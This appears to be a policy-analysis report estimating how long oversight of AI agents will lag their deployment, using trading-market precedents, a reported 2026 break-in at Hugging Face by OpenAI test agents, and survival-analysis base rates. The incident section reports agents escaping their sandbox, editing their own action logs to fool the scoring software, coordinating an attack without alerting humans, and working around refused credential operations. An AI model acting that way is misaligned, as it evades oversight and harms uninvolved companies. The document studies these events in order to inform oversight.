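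On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within little more than half an hour. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. The stock market had an automatic safeguard that would have halted all trading if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10%, but the index fell by 9.16% at its worst, so trading was not halted. A smaller safeguard in the futures market did pause trading there for five seconds, and prices in that market steadied soon afterwards.

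The SEC approved new circuit breakers on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. If the price of a covered share moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. This hurried first version began as a six-month trial, covered only large companies, and didn't apply at the start or end of the trading day. Trading in a fund could continue while shares it held were paused. Six days after the approval, a few mistaken trades in the Washington Post Company's shares triggered the first pause.

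In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to run automatic risk checks on orders before they reached an exchange. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011. McGowan had warned in a 2010 article that without such checks a trader could send hundreds of thousands of faulty orders in the two minutes it usually took to fix a glitch.

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Risk checks had been compulsory for a year by then. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could block further orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in October 2013.

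Europe took longer. A committee of the European Parliament voted to make traders leave every order open for at least half a second. London's financial firms lobbied hard against the package of rules, and the final law left the half-second rule out. The law did require firms to test their trading software, set limits on orders and have an emergency stop. It applied from 3 January 2018, a year later than planned, because regulators and firms hadn't finished the data systems it needed.

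The slowest control to arrive was a complete record of who had ordered what. After the 2010 crash the SEC had no single source for this, and its interim system left out the third of trading that took place away from exchanges. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a full audit trail. Brokers began reporting share orders to it in June 2020, and the part that identifies customers took until 2024.

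| Control on automated trading | Date | After the 2010 crash | After mass adoption (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single shares approved | June 2010 | 5 weeks | 4 years |
| Pre-trade checks take effect | July 2011 | 14 months | 5 years |
| European rules apply | January 2018 | 7.7 years | 12 years |
| US audit trail receives share orders | June 2020 | 10.1 years | 14 years |

Measured from mass adoption, these lags are no shorter than those for slower technologies. Binding laws on online payments and connected devices came two years after mass adoption, and required standards came after four and six years. Machine speed did not prompt regulators to act before the crash. The brakes came very quickly afterwards, but the audit trail took longer.

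### Why the brakes came first

A few exchanges handled most of the trading, so a change to their software reached almost everyone. The SEC could approve that change without waiting for Congress. The losses were also visible within minutes, and people could agree without an investigation that one cent was too low a price for a large company's shares. The market's experience with a cruder version of the same brake, in use since the late 1980s, also helped.

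The audit trail had few of these advantages. Every broker and exchange had to send records in a common format and link them to customers. In 2012 the industry still hadn't worked out what the system would cost or who would pay for it. Markets could also keep running without it, so each postponement did little visible damage.

Card networks and model developers are the nearest equivalents of the exchanges for agents. But no regulator has authority over agents comparable to the SEC's over stock exchanges, and much of the harm agents do is hard to see. A shopper will notice an unwanted shirt when it arrives, but a company may not notice for months that an agent has copied its customer list. So a quick brake is more likely for payments than for data.

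### What the 22- and 27-second figures measure

*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) argues that a process in which a person reads an alert, assesses it and withdraws access is "structurally incapable of intervening" against fast attacks. It supports this with two figures from security companies' annual reports, 27 seconds from CrowdStrike and 22 seconds from Mandiant. The figures measure different things, and neither measures how long an AI agent takes to carry out an attack.

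CrowdStrike's figure of 27 seconds is a "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised computer to another on the same network. It was the fastest case the company saw in 2025. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes, which gives a well-staffed security team a chance to respond.

Mandiant's 22 seconds is the median time for one criminal group that has broken in to hand its access to a second group, which may then steal data or demand a ransom. In 2022 the handover took more than eight hours, so defenders can no longer count on a quiet period after an intrusion that looks minor. But the figure doesn't show how soon the second group does any damage. Both figures also include attacks by people using ordinary automated tools.

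Better evidence about AI comes from people who have watched attackers use it. A statement for a June 2026 hearing, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes attackers using AI to exploit newly announced flaws before defenders can install the fixes, and then moving quickly through the network. It concludes that industry standards are based on human response times and are insufficient against this threat. If so, some security standards will need rewriting before they can be used for agents.

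### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. Because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, the case is weak evidence of how often deployed agents will do such things, but much better evidence of how long people take to notice.

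The table counts days from the first recorded action in the attack. The earlier warnings come from a letter to OpenAI by Casar (2026), a member of Congress. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives the dates of the attack, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates of OpenAI's discovery.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
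|---|---|---|
| 26 May | −44 | Agents first get past OpenAI's barrier to the internet |
| 27 June | −12 | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, but tests continue |
| 5 July | −4 | The systems flag activity again, and tests continue |
| 9 July | 0 | First recorded action in the attack |
| 11 July | 2 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | 4 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
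| 16 July | 7 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | 10 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | 11 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | 12 | OpenAI admits this publicly |
| 31 July | 22 | Two leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 26 August | 48 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| 9 October | 92 | News breaks that the White House has made incident reporting compulsory |

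OpenAI's report puts the start of the main attack on 8 July, not 9 July. Time zones may explain the difference, since the first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC, when it was still the evening of 8 July in California.

*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told Bloomberg the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks. Some stages may have gone that fast, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, so people had time to intervene.

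Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system sorting through the company's security data flagged it after connecting several signals. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

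OpenAI had more information about its agents than Hugging Face did, yet it discovered the attack about a week after it ended. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) quotes people familiar with the company who said that many tests ran at once and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Speed contributed to the delay in that sense, but OpenAI's systems had raised two alarms before the attack began, and the company let the tests continue both times.

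Forlini reports that outside investigators found the agents had also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the software that scored the test. Logs that agents can edit are a poor basis for monitoring, even when they look complete. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and some 700 of them joined the attack, but according to Casar, none alerted a human.

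Officials responded fairly quickly. The subcommittee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat wrote a letter expressing concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule required companies to report incidents with internal models, and that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after finding that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*).

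The White House requirement followed a different set of incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links it to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department in October. A person could fill in 20 forms in a few days, so machine speed can't explain why the submissions went unreported for months.

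The White House statement described reporting as an obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, so the requirement counts as a response but not as effective oversight. Reporting also came first here, whereas the first new rule in share trading after the crash was one to slow or halt trading. A duty to report helps officials understand past incidents but won't stop one in progress.

### Multiplying speed by time

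The harm an agent does before someone stops it depends on how fast it acts and how long it keeps going:

N = r × t

Here N is the number of actions before intervention, r is the number of actions per minute and t is the response time in minutes. Dubach gives 17,613 recorded actions over about four and a half days, or 6,480 minutes:

r = 17,613 / 6,480 = 2.7 actions a minute

That average is low enough that a busy person could match it for a while, though not for four days without a break. Because the agents worked faster at times, the next table adds a faster, hypothetical attack in which each of the 700 agents acts once a minute.

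| What stops the attack | Response time | Actions at 2.7 a minute | Actions at 700 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, until day four | 4.5 days | 17,613 | 4.5 million |
| A responder who gets an alert | 1 hour | 163 | 42,000 |
| An automatic limit | 1 second | 1 | 12 |

A person responding within an hour would have prevented more than 99% of the actions at the speed of the real attack. At the faster speed, the same response would come too late to prevent 42,000 actions, and only the automatic limit keeps the number of completed actions small.

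The number of actions is only a rough measure of harm. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' actions failed. But the shopping agent needed only one successful action to buy the unwanted shirt, so neither a one-second nor a one-hour response would have been fast enough.

The table is also based on an automatic limit that works perfectly, which real limits don't. If a limit blocked 90% of harmful actions but let the agent keep trying, and nobody was watching, it would let through 10% of 17,613 actions, or about 1,760, over four and a half days. That is over ten times as many as would get through with no limit but a person who responds within an hour.

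A limit works far better if it shuts the agents down the first time it catches something. If it recognises each harmful action with probability q, the expected number that get through before the first catch is

(1 − q) / q

Even if q is only 10%, that comes to 0.9/0.1, or nine actions, however fast the agents work. This assumes that one detection stops all of them. If the system shut down each of the 700 agents separately, about 6,300 actions would get through. The formula also assumes that the limit has the same independent chance of catching each action, but an agent that learns what triggers the limit could get many more actions through.

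The drawback of this approach is false alarms. If a shutdown rule reacts to one harmless action in 1,000, an agent taking 2.7 actions a minute would stop about every six hours. A company might accept that in a hacking test but not for an agent that answers customers. Staff who get tired of restarting an agent may also switch the rule off.

Dubach recommends stopping a test when it crosses a security boundary, even if the agents' behavior is scientifically interesting. Under this rule, the alarm of 27 June could have ended the tests 12 days before the attack.

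### Whether people can oversee agents at this speed

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi are right that nobody can read, assess and act on an alert in 27 seconds. Their stronger claim, that human intervention at this speed is "an architectural impossibility", is true of approving or stopping individual actions as they happen, but people can also decide beforehand what a system may do.

Engineers have long relied on such limits. A boiler explodes much faster than anyone can react, so the 1852 steamboat law capped the pressure and required tests before a voyage. The futures market's five-second pause worked the same way, since a person had chosen the rule in advance and the computer only had to apply it.

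Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's solution also relies on limiting what agents can do. They propose a gateway between agents and a company's systems that would decide within a tenth of a second whether to allow an action, change it, block it or hold it for a person to review. The design is theoretical, and they haven't tested it in use. The gateway could control only agents whose traffic passes through it, and a survey they cite found that fewer than half of deployed agents are actively monitored.

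Limits set in advance work only if they measure the right thing and are connected to something that can stop the activity. The stock market's old circuit breaker was tied to an index, so it didn't trigger when individual shares fell to a cent. Knight's limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop its trading. Some harms also fall within any reasonable limit. A $30 cap wouldn't have stopped the agent from buying a $25 shirt, even though the user objected to its buying anything at all.

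Unlike boilers, agents can also look for ways around the controls on them. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its most sensitive credential stores, but the agents still opened one item that contained 136 keys. Machine speed makes this problem worse because an agent can try many alternatives before anyone sees the first refusal.

People can still oversee fast agents, but mostly by setting limits beforehand and correcting them afterwards. A response that takes hours is still useful for whatever the limits miss. Oversight fails if a company has neither limits nor such a response, or if it lets the agent keep running while it investigates an alarm.

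### The adjustment for each strand

Machine speed strongly affects response time, but the trading record gives little reason to think that speed alone changes the oversight lag. Most forecasts therefore need no adjustment to the central estimate, though the range can change where the evidence supports it.

| Strand | Central estimate | Early end of range | Late end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | No change | 1 year earlier | No change |
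| Standards | No change | No change | 1 year later |
| Liability | No change | No change | No change |

Agents' speed could bring the monitoring milestone sooner or delay it. A visible disaster can produce automatic brakes quickly. Trading's pre-trade checks took effect 14 months after the crash, while online payments and connected devices took about four years to go from the first large breach to a binding law. But a log and an engineer on call won't be enough for an agent that can do its damage in seconds, so fewer deployments will qualify. The milestone also requires operators to report incidents, and it won't arrive until the slowest requirement is met. The early end of the forecast moves one year earlier, rather than the nearly three years that trading saved, because only the brakes came faster and trading is a single precedent.

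The late end of the forecast range for standards is one year later because standards will have to specify automatic limits and response times, and someone will have to work out how to test them. The extension is one year because Europe postponed its trading rules by that long. It could be too cautious if standards bodies can borrow limits that card networks or model developers already use.

The liability forecast gets no adjustment for machine speed. A fast agent can cause a larger loss, which may make a lawsuit more worthwhile, but it doesn't speed up courts or legislatures.

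Automatic brakes need a separate forecast because they can arrive long before full monitoring. After the 2010 crash, they took between five weeks and 14 months to arrive. The same interval after the end of the Hugging Face attack runs from mid-August 2026 to September 2027. This forecast applies only where a few companies control a point that agents must pass through, such as a payment network or a model developer's service. OpenAI reported on 26 August that it had introduced faster ways to detect and stop unsafe tests, which fits the early end of the range, but those changes cover its research systems, not the agents its customers use.

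## Calculating a base rate from the timelines

Forecasters need a base rate before they can add or subtract a year for machine speed. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, made an early attempt at one in *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, notes from June 2013. Branwen estimated the lag at over 5 years for high-frequency trading, over 6 years for self-driving cars and about 30 years for hacking. Branwen's concern was that if politicians are this slow, an AI could become far more powerful over half a decade or more before they had any real control of it.

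### Updating Branwen's estimates

The first two estimates were censored cases, because Branwen didn't think effective rules existed yet. Both can now be brought up to date.

| Case | Branwen's estimate in 2013 | What has happened since the start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading, from 2005 | Over 5 years | 6 years to US pre-trade checks, 13 to European rules, 15 to the US audit trail |
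| Self-driving cars, from 2005 | Over 6 years | 16 years to federal crash reporting, over 21 to a required standard |
| Hacking, from the mid-1960s | About 30 years | About 20 years to US computer crime laws |

Branwen expected no significant regulation of high-frequency trading for years, and in Europe it took another four and a half. But the US pre-trade checks had already been in force for two years when Branwen wrote. The notes describe the early American rules as having done little, which is a fair conclusion given Knight Capital's losses.

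The start dates are less consistent. Branwen defines the lag as starting when a technology becomes feasible and dates high-frequency trading to 1998, so its lag was already 15 years in 2013. The self-driving estimate starts in 2005, when several driverless vehicles finished a desert race, 15 years before the public could hail a driverless car.

Three cases are too few to calculate a base rate, and hacking is a poor case to include because nobody released it as a product. The timelines in the earlier sections provide twelve cases with more consistent dates.

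### Twelve cases in one table

The last three columns below give the lag, in years, from first commercial release to effective oversight in each strand. A minus sign means oversight came first, and a dash means there is no clear date.

| Technology | Release | First response | Monitoring | Standards | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers | 1805 | 59 | 96 | 103 | – |
| Steamboats | 1807 | 23 | 46 | 45 | 31 |
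| Electricity | 1882 | −1 | 7 | 15 | – |
| Cars | 1896 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 20 |
| Passenger aircraft | 1914 | −3 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Online payments | 1995 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| High-frequency trading | 1998 | 12 | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| Cloud computing | 2006 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Smartphones | 2007 | 4 | 4 | Over 19 | 4 |
| Drones | 2010 | −3 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Connected devices | 2011 | 2 | 15 | 13 | – |
| Driverless cars | 2020 | −9 | 1 | Over 6 | – |

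The standards column repeats the dates from the earlier tables, with pre-trade checks counted as the standard for high-frequency trading. The dates for monitoring and liability require more judgement, so the next table shows which event each one refers to.

| Technology | Monitoring | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers | Compulsory examinations in Britain (1901) | – |
| Steamboats | Government-paid inspections (1853) | Explosion treated as evidence of negligence (1838) |
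| Electricity | New York cuts down dangerous wires (1889) | – |
| Cars | Federal powers over makers (1966) | *MacPherson* ruling (1916) |
| Passenger aircraft | Federal airworthiness checks (1926) | – |
| Online payments | Logging standard covers about half of card spending (2007) | Cap on cardholders' losses (1970s) |
| High-frequency trading | US audit trail (2020) | Knight Capital fine (2013) |
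| Cloud computing | EU duty to report breaches (2018) | Capital One fine (2020) |
| Smartphones | Apple and Google both remove malicious apps (2011) | W3 Innovations penalty (2011) |
| Drones | Remote identification (2024) | – |
| Connected devices | EU duty to report exploited flaws (2026) | – |
| Driverless cars | Federal crash reporting (2021) | – |

Some of these controls would barely pass the test set for agents, which requires both monitoring of most deployments and compulsory incident reports. New York's wire-cutting is among the weakest. The steamboat date is among the firmest, because the 1852 act created a permanent Steam Boat Inspection Service, as Bernhardt (2008) describes in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. Most of the dates also record when the first place imposed a control, and other places often followed much later. For both reasons, the lags in the table are probably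 too short.

The median is the time by which at least half the cases have reached the milestone. The median for first response is three years. Agents got their first response in February 2026, about two years after release, when NIST's draft paper on agent identity appeared.

The liability column has a median of 14 years, but its six entries range from zero to 31 years and are too few and too mixed to support a fitted curve. Three are penalties that a company paid to a regulator, so they don't show that anyone compensated a victim. The column excludes Cruise's $1.5 million fine because it punished incomplete crash reports, not the crash.

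### Counting the cases that haven't finished

Smartphones have gone 19 years without a required standard and driverless cars six, so both are censored cases.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It counts each unresolved case for as long as it is known to have been waiting, then removes it without recording an event.

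At each time when one or more cases reach the milestone, the share still waiting becomes

S_new = S_old × (1 − d/r)

Here d is the number of cases that reach the milestone at that time, and r is the number still under observation just before it. As *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains, r falls when a case reaches the milestone and when a censored case drops out.

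Applied to required standards, the calculation goes as follows.

| Years since release | Event | Cases under observation (r) | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cloud computing gets a standard | 12 | 92% |
| 6 | Driverless cars drop out | 11 | 92% |
| 10 | Online payments | 10 | 83% |
| 12 | Passenger aircraft | 9 | 73% |
| 13 | Connected devices, high-frequency trading | 8 | 55% |
| 14 | Drones | 6 | 46% |
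| 15 | Electricity | 5 | 37% |
| 19 | Smartphones drop out | 4 | 37% |
| 45 | Steamboats | 3 | 24% |
| 72 | Cars | 2 | 12% |
| 103 | Factory boilers | 1 | 0% |

At ten years, for example, one of the ten remaining cases gets a standard, so the share still waiting falls by a tenth, from 92% to 83%. The share first drops below half at 14 years, which is the median. For monitoring, where all twelve cases have finished, the median is 12 years.

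The far end of the curve is unreliable. Clark and colleagues warn that the margin of error is often wide there because few cases remain. After year 19, this curve depends on three machines that were already on sale in the nineteenth century.

The method also assumes that a censored case, one that drops out before reaching the milestone, is as likely to reach it later as a case that stays in. That seems reasonable for driverless cars, which drop out at six years only because the service is new. It is more doubtful for smartphones, because the app stores' private rules may prevent a public standard from ever coming. If private rules have the same effect for agents, the Kaplan–Meier curve will underestimate how far oversight trails their deployment.

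### Fitting a lognormal curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimate moves in jumps and can't give a probability for, say, the next three years if no past case finished in that interval. A smooth curve can. The lognormal distribution is a common choice for waiting times, which can't be negative and usually include a few very long ones. It assumes that the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve. It has two parameters, the median m and the log standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the lags spread around the median. The share of cases finished by time t is

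F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Maximum likelihood finds the values of m and σ that make the observed data most probable, as NIST's *Maximum Likelihood* explains. It does this by maximising a product with one term for each case. For a finished case, the term is the curve's density at its lag, f(t). For a censored case, it is 1 − F(c), the probability of still waiting after c years.

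The next table gives the results for all twelve cases and for the seven technologies released since 1995. The 80% range runs from the median divided by e^(1.28σ) to the median multiplied by e^(1.28σ). A tenth of cases should fall below this range and a tenth above it.

| Strand and cases | Kaplan–Meier median | Lognormal median | σ | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, all twelve | 12 | 14 | 1.19 | 3 to 65 |
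| Monitoring, seven recent | 12 | 8 | 0.99 | 2 to 29 |
| Standards, all twelve | 14 | 21 | 0.90 | 7 to 66 |
| Standards, seven recent | 13 | 12 | 0.47 | 7 to 22 |

Treating the two unfinished cases among the recent seven as censored gives a lognormal median of about 12 years for standards. Dropping them or treating them as finished would give about 10.

The lognormal curve fits the full set of standards badly. It implies that 36% of technologies have a required standard after 15 years, whereas the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 63%. The lags fall into two groups, one from five to 15 years and the other from 45 to 103, and a single bell curve peaks in the gap between them. A different curve might fit better, but a dozen cases are too few to show which. In NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, ten of 20 units failed within 500 hours and the other ten were still working. Lognormal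 and Weibull curves fitted those data almost equally well, with scores of 154.39 and 154.27.

The seven recent technologies are the better reference class for agents because, like agents, they arrived when regulators, standards bodies and product liability law already existed. Choosing them by release date also avoids the mistake of excluding steamboats, boilers and cars because their lags look too long. The forecasts therefore start from a median of 8 years for monitoring and 12 for standards, both counted from first release. Most of the seven spread faster than the older technologies, so any further adjustment for fast adoption has to compare agents with the seven, since comparing agents with steamboats would count the same speed twice.

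Some arguments suggest that oversight of AI will come faster still. *Accountability in AI* (2021) found that AI seemed to go from widespread discussion of principles to EU regulatory proposals about twice as fast as data protection did. But proposals come early in the process, and the later stages may not be as quick. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that society spent decades debating seat belts and has only a fraction of that time for AI. This gives regulators a reason to hurry but doesn't show that they will.

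### Allowing for the time already waited

Most agents date from 2024 or later, so by the end of 2026 the wait has lasted about two and a half years. Any outcome in which oversight arrived sooner has been ruled out. The chance of reaching the milestone within a further time s, after waiting a time a, is

(F(a + s) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

The formula divides the share of cases that finish between a and a + s by the share still waiting at a.

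For monitoring, the recent cases give F(2.5) = 0.113 and F(5.5) = 0.340. The chance of effective monitoring within three more years is therefore

(0.340 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.256

or about 26%. The table repeats the calculation for other periods and for the full set of cases.

| Further wait | Monitoring, seven recent | Monitoring, all twelve | Standards, seven recent | Standards, all twelve |
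|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 years | 39% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| 10 years | 62% | 41% | 53% | 28% |

The estimated chance of a required standard by the end of 2029 is about one in twenty with either reference class, but the estimate for the end of 2036 is nearly twice as high with one class as with the other.

The monitoring figure is much less reliable. Crash reports became compulsory for driverless cars one year after release, which on a logarithmic scale is as far below the median of 8 years as 64 years is above it. Excluding driverless cars raises the median for the recent cases to 12 years and lowers the chance of effective monitoring within three years from 26% to 7%. The near-term forecast for monitoring therefore depends largely on whether agents resemble driverless cars. One important difference is that no agency has a power over AI agents like the one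 the road safety regulator used to order those reports.

### Leaving cases out

Leaving out one case at a time shows how much the result depends on any single case. Across all twelve cases, the Kaplan–Meier median for standards stays between 14 and 15 years. The lognormal median varies more, from 17 years without factory boilers to 24 without cloud computing. For the recent cases, the lognormal median ranges from 10 years without smartphones to 14 without cloud computing. Counting FedRAMP as the required standard for cloud computing was generous, so the estimate of 12 years for recent cases may be slightly too short.

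Errors in the longest lags have little effect on the Kaplan–Meier median. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) dates the Massachusetts boiler law to 1907, a year before the state's detailed rules. The electricity case counts a code that insurers promoted, so the boiler case could similarly count the standards that the insurer Hartford developed in the 1880s, which Brennan mentions in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. That would cut the boiler lag from 103 years to about 80, but the median would stay at 14 because 80 is still above it.

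It is less clear whether the 1926 aircraft rules meet the standard. They were fairly basic, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the authorities tightened them significantly after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. If aircraft oversight met the standard only then, its lag is at least 42 years instead of 12, and the median rises to 15.

Leaving out one case at a time is not a sufficient test, because many of the cases share regulators and laws and so are not independent. The Federal Trade Commission appears in the histories of online payments, smartphones and connected devices. Drones came under the aviation regulator, and driverless cars under a law written for ordinary cars. A slow decade at one agency could lengthen several lags at once. A stricter test is to remove whole families of cases, which gives a median lag for standards of 13 to 15 years.

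| Cases removed | Median lag for standards |
|---|---|
| None | 14 years |
| Steamboats and factory boilers | 13 years |
| Cars and driverless cars | 13 years |
| Aircraft and drones | 15 years |
| Online payments, smartphones and connected devices | 15 years |

Overlap between cases makes the estimate less certain even where it doesn't move the median. The margin of error on the logarithm of the median is roughly σ/√n, where n is the number of independent cases. With seven recent cases, the 80% confidence interval for the median for standards is about 10 to 15 years. If overlap makes the seven cases only as informative as four independent ones, the interval widens to about 9 to 16 years.

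### Cases that never made it into the table

Histories of regulation usually include a technology because somebody regulated it. Bartrip repeats a complaint that historians concentrate on reforms that succeeded and neglect those that failed. Some failed attempts to regulate steamboats are recorded. Langlois and colleagues describe an explosion on the *Aetna* in New York harbour in 1824, which killed 13 people and prompted a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. That bill soon died and another failed in 1832, and both appear in this history only because a later bill passed.

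Famous disasters are overrepresented for a similar reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that many industries introduced rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents, citing a medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 and led to compulsory approval of new drugs. Such cases are easy to find because the disaster and the law are linked. Langlois and colleagues call this tendency "the bias of the spectacular", and note that people in the 1980s thought flying was becoming more dangerous when it was becoming safer. Oversight of a technology that does steady, unspectacular damage may take longer to arrive than the table suggests.

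Adding hypothetical cases can test how much the missing ones might matter. Suppose historians had overlooked two comparable technologies that had gone 20 years without a required standard. Adding them as censored cases raises the Kaplan–Meier median for standards from 14 years to 15. Adding a third raises it to 45, because just over half the cases then still lack a standard at 15 years, and the next technology to get one is the steamboat, at 45 years.

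Removing cases from the table barely changes the median, but adding slow ones can change it a lot. Some of the missing technologies never got a standard because they never did much harm, so they are weak evidence about agents, which have already done some. But just three relevant omissions would make the base rate several times too short. This is the strongest reason to set the late end of the range for standards beyond the fitted 22 years.

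### Changing the start date

The choice of start date affects the result more than removing any single case does. The table gives the median lag before a required standard, using every case with usable dates.

| Clock starts at | Cases | Median lag for standards |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 12 | 14 years |
| First serious accident or breach | 12 | 9 years |
| Mass adoption | 11 | 5 years |

The mass-adoption row omits driverless cars, which have reached neither milestone. The lag for drones in that row is negative because their standard arrived before mass adoption. Counting from invention would make the lag longer. Gross et al. (2018) found that energy technologies took from 20 to almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread deployment, and little of that time has to do with regulators.

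The lognormal curve works only with the first row, the lags from release, because it can't include negative values. Four of the eleven lags from mass adoption are negative, and so is one of the lags from the first accident. Those two start dates can still be used to check a forecast made from release.

Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* gives a shorter figure, a median of about 67 months for AI. It uses the Governance Lag Index, which runs from when a failure is documented to when a regulator can enforce a law. The closest comparison is therefore the nine years from the first serious accident, though that period ends with a required standard instead.

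The medians give dates for agents that range from 2031 to 2038. Fourteen years from release in 2024 gives 2038, or 2036 with the 12-year median for recent technologies. Nine years from the break-in at Hugging Face gives 2035. Five years from mass adoption gives the start of 2031 for software work and the end of 2033 for the whole economy. Agents are spreading faster than most of these technologies did, which makes the earlier dates more plausible if institutions mostly respond to how many people use a technology. If institutions instead need a fairly fixed number of years to understand a new technology and agree on a specification, the later dates are more plausible.

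## Adjusting the base rate for faster adoption

The base rates of 8 years for monitoring and 12 years for standards come from seven recent technologies, most of which spread more slowly than agents. Five of the seven have reached mass adoption, taking between 3 and 12 years from release. The median for all seven is 8 years, with drones and driverless cars counted as unfinished cases. Agents are likely to reach mass adoption in about 2 years in software work and 5 years in the economy as a whole. If institutions move faster when a technology spreads faster, the base rates are too long for agents.

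### Two hypotheses about the lag

Under the fixed hypothesis, the lag is a set number of calendar years, because the pace of legislatures, courts and standards bodies doesn't depend on how fast a technology spreads. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the policy cycle takes five to 20 years, and calculates that US agencies had never updated 68% of the federal regulations on the books in 2017. Airbnb grew from 21,000 guest arrivals in 2009 to 80 million in 2016 while cities were still working out whether they could regulate it. However, Deloitte has some interest in making governments look slow because it sells them advice, and a regulation that has never been updated may still work.

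Under the proportional hypothesis, the lag shrinks in step with diffusion time, because institutions respond to visible use and harm. An essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog takes a strong version of this view from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks society's ability to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new technology. If so, a technology can't get far ahead of society. But quick adaptation by users is weak evidence of quick adaptation by institutions, because a shopkeeper can learn to use an agent in an afternoon without regulators learning how to oversee it.

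An economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A company can learn about a technology's dangers by scaling it up or by waiting. If regulators learn mainly from scale, the lag should be roughly proportional to adoption time, and if they learn mainly from time, it should be fixed. The paper favors a cap on how much a technology can scale up per unit of time, adjusted as evidence comes in. This would slow adoption so that regulators could keep up, instead of speeding up regulation.

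A worked example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose an earlier technology took eight years to go from 10% to 50% adoption, and regulators brought it under control six years after the 10% mark. On a logistic curve, its steepness was 2.197/8 = 0.275 a year. The log-odds of adoption when oversight arrived were therefore

−2.197 + 6 × 0.275 = −0.55

which is 37% adoption. Now suppose agents make the same climb in two years, four times as fast.

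| Case | 10% to 50% | Lag after the 10% mark | Adoption when oversight arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier technology | 8 years | 6 years | 37% |
| Agents, proportional lag | 2 years | 1.5 years | 37% |
| Agents, fixed lag | 2 years | 6 years | 99% |

If the climb takes two years and the lag is fixed, almost everyone who will ever use agents has them before oversight arrives. The surveys suggest a slower climb, though. At the steepness measured for large organisations, 0.69 a year, the climb takes 3.2 years, and with a fixed lag oversight arrives at 87% adoption. At 0.34 a year, the slower rate used for the whole economy, the climb takes 6.5 years and oversight arrives at 46% adoption, so at that rate the two hypotheses give fairly similar results.

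### Testing the hypotheses on past cases

Ten of the twelve technologies in the base-rate table have a date for mass adoption. Their diffusion time, counted here from release to mass adoption, ranges from three years for smartphones to 52 for passenger aircraft. Under the fixed hypothesis, the lag in calendar years should vary little from case to case, while under the proportional one, the lag divided by diffusion time should vary less.

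The next table compares the two using the standard deviation of the logarithms, which treats a doubling from 5 to 10 years the same as one from 50 to 100. A smaller number means a better fit. The table omits two cases: smartphone standards, which are unfinished, and liability for online payments, where the lag was zero.

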